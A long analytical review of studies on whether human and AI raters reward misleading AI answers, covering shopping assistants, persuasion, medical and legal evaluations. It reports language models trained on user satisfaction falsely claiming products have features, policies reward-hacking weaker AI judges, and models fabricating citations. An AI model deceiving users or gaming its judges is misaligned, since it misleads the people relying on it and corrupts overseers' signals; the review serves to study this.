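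*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 position paper by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argues that unclear concepts, fragile datasets and weak causal tests lead researchers to overinterpret what models do. The sophistry experiment had a better causal test than many because it compared the same model under flawed and perfect rewards. Its weakness was that readers could not tell how bad the flawed reward was.

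Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew fits that description. Chandna and colleagues question how often it happens when paid raters supply the feedback.

### Other experiments that put trained models in front of people

Few researchers have repeated the human part of the comparison. The closest study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), concerns a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features the customer could not. The assistant therefore had the information it needed to tell the truth, which avoids the main flaw in the reading experiment. If the table didn't specify a feature, the assistant could say so.

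A larger language model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations before learning whether the product met their needs. As training on these choices continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases got worse. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants, one trained on feedback given immediately after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out.

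| Feedback used in training | Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Rating afterwards | Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A purchase scored 1 if it was the cheapest product that met the customer's requirement and −1 if it didn't meet the requirement. Buying nothing scored 0. The two assistants earned almost the same immediate rating, so a developer could not have used that rating to tell which one gave good advice. However, the people in this study never used the assistant from before preference training. The study shows that the timing of feedback matters, but the evidence that training made the advice worse comes only from simulated customers.

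The same group examined these models further in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They compared Llama 3 8B before and after training on immediate satisfaction, using another language model to classify its replies to customers. When the table showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the share of replies claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the table did not specify the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

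The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities and found that its claims had diverged from those estimates, so the false claims did not seem to come from confusion about the facts. This is more troubling than a model learning to argue better for a guess, because this model had the correct information and gave the customer something else. The study did not measure whether people believed the false claims. Shopping may also be unusually likely to encourage such behaviour, since the rating came from a customer who wanted good news and could not check it.

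*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did measure how a reward model affects people, on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. In some conversations, a reward model that predicted changes of opinion chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. With open-weight models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points. For the smallest of these models, the average change rose from about 6 points to about 9.

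Across the study, the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues link persuasion to the number of factual claims in a conversation, which suggests that the models persuaded people by supplying more apparent evidence. Persuasion was the goal, so this is not unintended sophistry. Participants also reported only their political opinions, not whether they thought each claim was true. But the study shows that a reward model trained on human reactions can find replies that persuade people whose reactions were not in its training data.

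### The same pattern with AI judges

Researchers can run longer and larger experiments when a language model is the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was right. It could read the whole problem and the written solution, so the experiment avoided the flaw in the reading study.

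The trained model's accuracy began slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and peaked at about 73%. Further training led to over-optimisation, in which the model's accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues may have observed only the early improvement, since nobody knows how their model would have performed with much longer training.

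The DeepMind team reduced the problem by having the model also play a critic who challenged each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers reached about 77%. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer.

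In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one AI judge accepted 47–54% of wrong answers late in training, and the others accepted 76–99%. In one case, a judge approved 31 as the answer to a problem whose answer was 41. One model's accuracy stayed flat under the judges but rose by 5.4 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correctness instead. Another model made no detectable progress with either reward, so its flat accuracy is not evidence against the judges.

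## What doctors find when they review medical answers

The last of those experiments used language models as judges, but medical developers can ask doctors, who should be harder to impress. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between AI answers, and concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that ranking models by these choices is a poor guide to which model is safest. When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy between two answers, they nearly always chose the one they considered more accurate.

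### Choices and scores from the same clinicians

The data come from MOOVE, a clinician-led evaluation platform. A clinician reads a medical question and two answers, without knowing which of 13 models wrote them, and picks the better answer. Clinicians also score the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or omits a key constraint, and −2 means it is dangerous or materially misleading. The researchers count both as failures. The questions cover 76 specialties and have a median length of 46 words.

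Because the same person chose and scored, the researchers could check whether clinicians picked the answer they had scored as safer. This check needs full scores for both answers, which were available for only 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. The "safety contradiction rate" is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer had the lower score. It was 2.1% for accuracy and 4.0% for harmlessness. The "safety non-informativeness rate" also counts ties, and was 39.0% for accuracy and 46.0% for harmlessness. Subtracting one rate from the other separates the ties:

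| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower | Higher-scored answer chosen, when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 39–46% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on a given safety criterion. Nearly all of these are ties, and a tie doesn't show that the clinician ignored safety. If both answers are accurate, choosing the clearer one doesn't harm the patient. If both are equally dangerous, choosing the clearer one doesn't help the patient, and a model trained on that choice would learn to present dangerous advice more clearly. The scale has only five points, so some ties may hide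 small differences that the clinician noticed. In about 80% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored higher on at least one of the four criteria.

The 97% figure has its own weakness because the same clinician made both judgments of each answer. A clinician may form an early impression of an answer and let it influence every score, as Hosking and colleagues suspected their crowdworkers did. The figure would then partly measure how consistent clinicians are with themselves.

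Errors the clinician missed are a bigger problem. A doctor who overlooked the kidney disease in the enoxaparin example would prefer the polished answer and score it as accurate, and the study would count this as agreement between preference and safety. Measuring the false positive rate would require a second panel to determine which answers were wrong.

### What the surface features measure

The researchers then asked which features of the answers best predicted the clinicians' choices. They fitted a separate statistical model to each group of features and compared the fits using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

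pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

The pseudo-R² is 0 if the features are useless and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. Differences in safety scores (accuracy and harmlessness) alone reached 0.551, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 73% for the clinician's actual choice. Differences in length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588 alone, or 75%. All the features together reached 0.731, or 83%.

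Elhassan and colleagues present the two values as shares of the explained preference, 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface. These shares treat the two groups as separate, but they overlap heavily, since their values add up to more than 1. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408 could belong to either group. Clinicians usually considered the answer they chose both safer and either clearer or more complete, and the data don't establish which judgment came first.

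The word "surface" is also misleading. Only length is a plain property of the text. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness, and both can be real merits. Doctors are more likely to follow a clear plan correctly, and a complete plan is less likely to omit a test the patient needs.

Refusals and advice to seek urgent care barely predicted clinicians' choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.0002. Both were rare, so they could not have explained many choices even if clinicians had strong views about them. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

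The surface share was more than half in all six specialty groups that the researchers analysed separately, ranging from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. They take this as confirmation that expertise doesn't make people less swayed by fluent writing. But the study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether clinicians are more or less swayed than other people.

### Why a preference ranking is not a safety ranking

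Elhassan and colleagues also used the clinicians' choices to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then compared each model's strength with how often it failed. Their main table covers twelve of the 13 models:

| Model, most preferred first | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
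| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
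| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The study's figure gives a rank correlation of −0.64 and a Pearson correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The minus sign is ambiguous. If higher numbers meant stronger preference, preferred models failed less often, which would contradict the study's title. If the researchers used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models failed more often.

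Neither reading matches the table. Both correlations between preference strength and harmlessness failures are about −0.06, effectively zero, when recalculated from the twelve rows. (The rank correlation is +0.06 if rank numbers replace preference strength.) The missing thirteenth model cannot explain the discrepancy, because no result for it could move the rank correlation more than about 0.27 from zero. The text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores, but the only negative average in the table is −0.09, for the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth.

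A correlation near zero still supports the claim that preference is not a safety ranking, though it does not show that clinicians favour dangerous models. The two most preferred models had overlapping confidence intervals for preference strength, yet one failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the other, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. A hospital that chose between them by preference alone would ignore that difference.

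Differences in the cases make even this result hard to interpret, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Each specialty chose which models to test, and only some models received images. On electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, compared with 0.3% in endocrinology, where the typical question was 15 words long. The five models that worked with images failed on accuracy 26% to 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 18% for the other seven. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which questions it received.

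Removing the five image models makes the result more favourable to the researchers' argument. Among the other seven, the rank correlation between preference strength and failures is 0.21 for harmlessness and 0.70 for accuracy, so the preferred models tended to fail more often. With only seven models, neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two Llama models also strongly influence the accuracy correlation, yet they seem to have had few accuracy ratings, judging by the wide confidence intervals around their average scores.

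The researchers' analysis of answer length is also hard to reconcile with the main table. It reports harmlessness failures in 22.6% of short answers and 49.7% of long ones, but no model in the main table had a failure rate above 18.0%. The two analyses must have counted failures or selected answers differently. In the length analysis, the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate among short answers, with a correlation of 0.62, but the correlation among long answers was 0.01. This could mean that length distracts clinicians from errors, or that long answers went with harder cases.

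Clinicians can choose the more accurate answer every time and still produce a ranking that puts the more dangerous model first. Suppose model A gives an excellent answer (+2) to 90% of questions and a dangerous one (−2) to the other 10%, while model B gives a good answer (+1) to all of them. A clinician who always chooses the more accurate answer picks A in 90% of comparisons. The contradiction rate is zero and A ranks first, even though only A gives dangerous answers. This happens because the ranking counts how often each model wins but not how harmful its losing answers are, which also matters to patients.

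A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the individual choices matter more for preference training than the ranking does. If the clinicians' scores reflect real accuracy, these choices would teach a reward model to favour the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is visible, and the clearer or longer answer when it is not. They would not teach it how serious an error is, because rejecting a fatal dose and rejecting a slightly outdated one each count as one comparison. Elhassan and colleagues did not train a model on the choices, so their evidence concerns what raters reward, not how training on those choices would affect a model.

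### Severe errors and what answers leave out

Incomplete medical advice can itself be unsafe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. They built the NOHARM benchmark from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, changing details to protect patients' identities. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, with ten variants of each.

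Language models proposed possible actions for every case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians reviewed the condensed list of 4,249. Three board-certified physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings, and at least two of the three were specialists. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

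The current version of the study, which includes tests from mid-2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction by this measure.

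In one case from Wu and colleagues, a doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma could continue the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose with preventive medication, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but its precautions could easily reassure a reader who did not know that the guidance is to stop the drug after such a reaction.

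That was wrong advice, which a knowledgeable reader can see. An omission is harder to notice, because the rater has to think of the missing essential test independently or see it in the competing answer. Pairwise comparison may therefore help when only one answer omits the test, but it can't help when both do.

The scoring may exaggerate the share of omissions. A language model compared each answer with the physicians' ratings, and it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor or a model might consider outside the question. Still, this grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and leaving out whole categories of action barely changed the models' ranking.

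If missing advice causes most severe errors, a clinician who rewards completeness may be rewarding safety, even though Elhassan and colleagues classify completeness as a surface feature in the EPFL study of clinicians' preferences. Wu and colleagues found that asking for complete advice improved the scores of general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. When they penalised answers longer than the longest expert reference, the order of the models hardly changed, so verbosity alone doesn't explain which models did well.

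A second experiment tested how doctors use such advice. Each of 101 generalist physicians worked on six cases, two with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat assistant and two with any resource they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the assistant had made. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the assistant's advice alone. Physicians who used AI typically exchanged only one or two messages with it per case.

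This is evidence that doctors don't simply accept whatever a fluent model recommends. But a doctor who leaves an action out of a plan after seeing it recommended may also not penalise an AI answer for omitting it when working as a rater. The study did not test this, and the physicians may have omitted some actions on purpose.

NOHARM measures error, not the effect of preference training. The researchers tested some older models but did not compare any model with its own version from before preference training. The panel also rated actions rather than choosing between answers.

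### Chatbot answers to contested health questions

In a 2026 BMJ Open study, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found much higher error rates, but according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), they designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. They asked five consumer chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic.

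HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that the experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. Five chatbots each answered ten questions in each of five fields, so those percentages represent 124 and 49 of 250 answers. They don't measure how often chatbots mislead ordinary users, because of the prompts and because the researchers ran the test in February 2025, on models that are now almost two years old.

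The kind of error matters more here than the rate. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that many answers contained hedging that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Earlier experiments found that raters and reward models penalise hedging. This penalty is harmful when the doubt is justified, but on a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, expressing doubt can be the error, and a preference for direct answers could help. A developer who simply rewarded cautious wording would make this problem worse.

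Like NOHARM, the audit tested finished products and provides evidence only about their errors. Its accuracy grades also don't measure which answers users would have preferred.

Newer models can do much better on narrower questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about injuries to a cartilage structure in the wrist. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. The reviewers found no potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini also tended to write harder text, at a US eleventh-grade reading level versus eighth or ninth grade for the others. But Hosking and colleagues found slightly fewer errors in complex answers, and neither sample is large enough to establish a general pattern.

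References are another sign of competence that takes time to check. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on an examination for orthopaedic trainees. The model matched or outperformed senior trainees, but a third of its references were made up or misrepresented their source. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning was sound. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently supplied references, with fabrication rates from 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

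A rater who rewards citations without opening them would favour the first two models, and so would reward apparent competence. Neither study asked raters to choose, so we don't know whether doctors do this. The results do show why checking a medical answer against a correct answer key isn't enough, since a training signal that tested only the final answer would fully reward a correct diagnosis with an invented source.

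### Whether doctors notice false evidence

The EPFL study could not measure how often doctors accept wrong answers, but a small German study measured this for research abstracts. The German study, *Hallucinated Evidence and Real-World Risk*, appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on 13 November 2026. The journal's theme page, *Generative Language Models Including ChatGPT*, lists it as a cross-sectional study based on vignettes, although some coverage called it a trial.

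In *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four hospitals each read four abstracts that GPT-5 had written. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they read and 23 of the 40 false ones, a false positive rate of 57.5%.

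The physicians gave accurate and false abstracts almost the same scores for structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43). They rated the accurate abstracts slightly higher for accuracy (3.15 against 2.88), but this difference could easily be due to chance. They gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on than to those they would not. Yesil concludes that polished writing misleads doctors into trusting false claims.

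The design can't support that conclusion. All the abstracts came from the same model, and the researchers gave no one plainly written versions for comparison. The physicians also supplied both the scores and the decisions, so someone who believed an abstract for another reason might have scored its structure more generously. The study does show that good structure did not help these readers tell true abstracts from false ones, because both kinds had it.

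The study's figures can illustrate what training on such judgments might do, although the study did not involve preference training. The odds that a physician would act on an accurate abstract were 2.55 times the odds for a false one. If a reward model learned exactly these odds, and the starting model wrote equal numbers of true and false abstracts, ideal training with β = 1 would raise the share of true ones from 50% to 72%. Doctors who accept most false abstracts could therefore still improve a model's accuracy, if they accept true ones even more often. However, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.96 to 6.73, so under the same assumptions the share of true abstracts after training could range from 49% to 87%.

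A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that bad AI advice affects doctors' decisions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing clinically significant errors that researchers had planted. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

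*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which appears to be a preprint of the same trial, reports that it took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because both groups had access to the model, the gap may reflect both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the trial measures how doctors respond to wrong advice, not whether preference training makes a model more likely to give it.

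## What lawyers find when they review legal answers

Legal questions often lack the known right answer that researchers have when they plant an error in a medical case. A lawyer can confirm some parts of an answer as firmly as a pharmacist confirms a dose, but other parts call for judgment, and good lawyers may disagree about them. When legal experts prefer an AI answer, it is therefore hard to tell whether they are responding to better law or only to better writing.

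### Existence, support and argument

An aunt worries that her nephew's part-time job leaves him too little time to study. She promises him a monthly stipend equal to his earnings if he quits, and he does. In US law, he can normally enforce the promise only if he gave something in exchange for it, known as "consideration". Suppose a model answers that he gave consideration, and cites *Hamer v. Sidway*, in which an uncle promised his nephew money for giving up alcohol and tobacco.

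Whether a case exists is a yes-or-no question that anyone with a legal database can answer in a minute. *Hamer*, for example, is a real New York decision from 1891. A model can also invent a case with a plausible name, court and date, which looks just as good as a real one. A program could look up each citation, so developers can reward real ones automatically.

To tell whether the case supports the claim, a rater has to know the decision or read it. If the model writes that the court enforced the uncle's promise because the nephew had relied on it, the citation is real but the statement is wrong. The court enforced the promise because the nephew had given up something he was legally free to do, which counted as consideration.

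Lawyers may not agree on whether the argument is good. The aunt may have been bargaining for her nephew to quit, or she may have been offering a gift with a condition attached. The question comes from a study of contracts teaching, and the professor who submitted it marked it as one the legal standard does not clearly resolve, so two lawyers could give equally good answers with opposite conclusions. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a whole document is good. In Stanford Law School's recorded interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, the contracts professor Julian Nyarko explains that even academics don't agree on what a good contract is, partly because few people have data on which clauses lead to disputes.

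### Professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues'

The aunt's question comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nyarko. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools, who all taught from the same casebook, submitted questions of the kind that students ask after class. The researchers kept 40: ten about a particular case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about how the law applies to new facts, and ten about policy.

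Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending at most about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to avoid bullet points and to write about 90 words, to match the length of the professors' sample answers.

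In August 2025, the professors judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. In each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, and they could flag any answer as harmful to learning.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors, average | Professors, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI–human comparisons won | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% | 3.0–51.2% |
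| Rate of harm flags | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 1.0–39.8% |

All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall, each choosing them at least 56% of the time. Lay readers of UK legal advice had also preferred a chatbot's answers to lawyers', but these judges were experts in the subject.

### The case that they recognised better answers

The professors teach this subject to first-year students, and many could have spotted a misstatement of *Hamer* from memory, which a crowdworker could not. Gemini won 77.2% of comparisons on questions about cases and statutes, where errors were easiest to recognise, and 74.2% on questions about new facts. If the AI answers had been winning on eloquence while getting the law wrong, their advantage should have been smaller on the questions about cases and statutes. The advantage was also similar whether or not the question's author thought it had a clear answer.

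Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors were choosing answers for their style. They measured seven features of each answer by counting words and analysing sentences, then estimated how each feature affected the odds of winning. A confident tone, references to legal authority and organisation made no detectable difference. Answers that were easier to read did slightly worse. Only length clearly helped, with an answer one standard deviation longer having about 1.9 times the odds of winning. The AI answers still won more often than the statistical model predicted from all seven features.

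Nyarko's impression, in the Stanford Law School interview, is that the AI answers were more complete, covering edge cases and exceptions, while professors tended to go straight to the point. Exceptions help a student understand a rule, so longer answers may have been rewarded partly for their substance.

The professors whose own answers won most often were no less likely to prefer the AI answers than their colleagues were. If those answers only looked good, one would expect the strongest writers to see through them. The judges were also less likely to choose the AI answer when other judges had rated the competing professor highly, so they weren't simply picking whatever sounded like a chatbot. Boston seems right to conclude, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, that the results weaken the simplest version of the complaint that professors rewarded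 mere polish. They are the strongest evidence so far that experts prefer AI answers because they are better.

### What the professors did not check

Nobody marked the answers for legal accuracy. The researchers asked the judges to consider accuracy, clarity and usefulness to students, but to "ultimately go with your holistic judgment". In a trial run, each choice took about 45 seconds, and just reading two 90-word answers takes 43 seconds at 250 words a minute. The researchers grouped the pairs by question, so judges saw some answers repeatedly and could read them faster, but they still had little time to look up a case.

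The harm flags come from the same quick readings. Assuming every flagged answer was truly harmful, the AI's answers were harmful as often as the professors' only if the judges caught harmful AI answers less than a third as reliably as harmful human ones. Lay raters showed a gap that large between assertive and cautious answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Contracts professors should do much better on basic contract law, so the AI's answers were probably harmful less often than the professors'. But the flags are a poor guide to the AI's actual error rate, which could be well above 3.5%.

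The comparison also favoured the AI because the professors answered from memory, as they would with students waiting. The study therefore does not show that a model beats a law professor who has time to look something up. The gap that remains after accounting for the seven style features may not reflect a difference in legal content either. Professors may also have rewarded how smoothly an explanation flows, which word counts cannot measure.

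Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than a calculated minimum. But under the study's formula, agreement can never fall below that minimum. If six judges split three to three, as they might by tossing coins, 40% of the pairs of judges agree, while the minimum is zero. A better benchmark is the roughly 63% agreement expected if each judge chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time regardless of its content. Agreement was about 77% on policy questions but only 65–68% in the other three categories.

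So the clearest sign of a shared standard comes from policy questions, which seldom have a right answer. A shared standard is valuable there, but it could consist of anything the profession likes, including thoroughness. Boston worries that a model that reliably reproduces the profession's middle view would homogenise a field that depends on disagreement.

NotebookLM's results are a further reason for doubt. Although it had the casebook's text, it won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini on questions the casebook answers, compared with 40% overall, so the text gave it no visible advantage. The researchers suggest that Gemini may already know first-year contract law well enough. Judges who were not checking answers against the casebook may also have had little reason to favor answers that followed it.

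To compare newer systems, the researchers had a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge another 42,652 pairs. Every AI system outranked the human average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The researchers chose this judge because its verdicts matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor's did. Its verdicts therefore extend the professors' preferences to new models but add no check on whether the answers are legally correct.

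### Audits that marked the law

An earlier study of law-school tutoring did grade the answers, and the results were much worse. According to TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and three other law professors gave three AI tools a patent law casebook that two of the professors had written. They asked 185 questions, some from their own students, and graded the answers themselves.

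| Tool | Harmful for learning | Incomplete or minor errors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| NotebookLM | 31% | 32% | 37% |

The professors concluded that AI was not ready to hold office hours. Both studies tested NotebookLM, and 31% of its answers were harmful in the patent study, compared with 3.6% in the contracts study. Better models probably account for part of the gap, since the patent study dates from early 2025 and the version of NotebookLM in the contracts study ran largely on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nyarko describes the same progress in his own teaching. When he gave students an AI tutor in autumn 2024, his team had to monitor every conversation and often correct the tutor.

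The studies also differed in subject and method. Patent law may be harder for a model than introductory contract law. The patent professors graded each answer on its own, whereas the contracts professors chose between two answers and could add a flag. The patent study had no human answers for comparison, which matters because one contracts professor's own answers were flagged as harmful nearly 40% of the time. Grading the contracts answers by the patent professors' method would show how many errors, if any, the quick comparisons missed. The published results are not enough to separate these explanations.

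Commercial research tools for lawyers look up documents before they answer, which should prevent invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures describe products from 2024 and should not be applied to today's. Newer tools may still fail for the same reason, because a tool can retrieve a real case and misdescribe it. The patent professors similarly concluded that limiting a model to a set text does not stop wrong answers.

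*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on a patent attorney examination. None reached the 90% accuracy expected of a professional. When patent experts reviewed the models' written justifications, they valued clarity and legal reasoning more than whether the answer was right. That can be sensible, since the questions had two options and a model could guess correctly for a bad reason. But training on these preferences would sometimes reward a well-argued wrong answer over a badly argued right one.

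Lawyers can also be no better than lay readers at judging documents outside their specialty. Nyarko's group asked Claude Opus to draft a company charter from a term sheet, a short summary of an investment deal. The charter looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts but does not specialise in venture financing. A colleague who does called it "total trash". A more structured process, developed over a week around standard industry documents, produced drafts that several specialists considered high quality. Nyarko describes this as an anecdote, not a rigorous study.

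### False authority in court

Court records include cases in which nobody checked a polished AI answer in time. In the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of a claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in their submissions, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

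Even checking whether a case exists briefly became less reliable. The judge attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library recounts that the research services Westlaw and Lexis initially added its full text and linked its citations, some of them to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

A false legal claim can be harder to spot when it cites a real case than when it cites an invented one. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the revised brief attributed invented quotations and legal propositions to real decisions. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, and the lawyer filed the brief without verifying them himself. After the other side complained,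 he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

In another Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. One of the lawyers said he had received the brief at the last minute.

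These cases show that trained readers miss false legal authority, but not that they miss it because the writing is polished. Some of the lawyers apparently never opened the decisions they cited. The reason matters little for preference training. A lawyer who doesn't read a cited case risks a fine and a damaged reputation, while a paid rater risks much less, so developers shouldn't assume that raters do a check that some lawyers skip.

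The number of recorded cases is rising quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's worldwide count at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of them decided that year. The count had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. UNC Law Library reports 1,058 US cases by early June. People representing themselves were responsible for about 60% of those, leaving roughly 420 involving lawyers.

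None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Social Science Space argues that the total is a very small share of US litigation, and would probably remain relatively small if it included undetected cases. The increase could come from wider use of AI or from closer checking by judges and opponents, even if the models were making fewer errors per answer. The database also includes only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed.

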